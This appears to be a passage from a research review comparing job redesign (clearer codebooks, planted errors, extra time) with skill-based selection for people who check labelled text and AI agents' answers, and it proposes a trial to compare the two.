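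For labelling text, the evidence also favours redesign over choosing people by background. A clearer codebook made crowd workers more consistent on one task, whereas Nakamura and colleagues could not detect a reliable benefit from education or following the news. But redesign does not always work, since the new display of a web agent's steps did not help people catch more wrong answers.

None of these experiments varied both the people and the job, so they cannot show whether changing both helps more than changing either alone. The gains may overlap, because good searchers in Peltier and Becker's study mostly searched for longer, and probes also made people search slightly longer in most of the experiments. Planted errors might therefore do little for a team of good searchers. But extra time might help skilled reviewers most, because they know what to check.

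A trial could compare job redesign with selection by hiring people with a wide range of work-sample scores, then giving a random half of them more time or planting errors in the work they check. If low scorers in the redesigned job caught as many real errors as high scorers in the ordinary one, the employer could either redesign the job or hire high scorers, whichever was cheaper.
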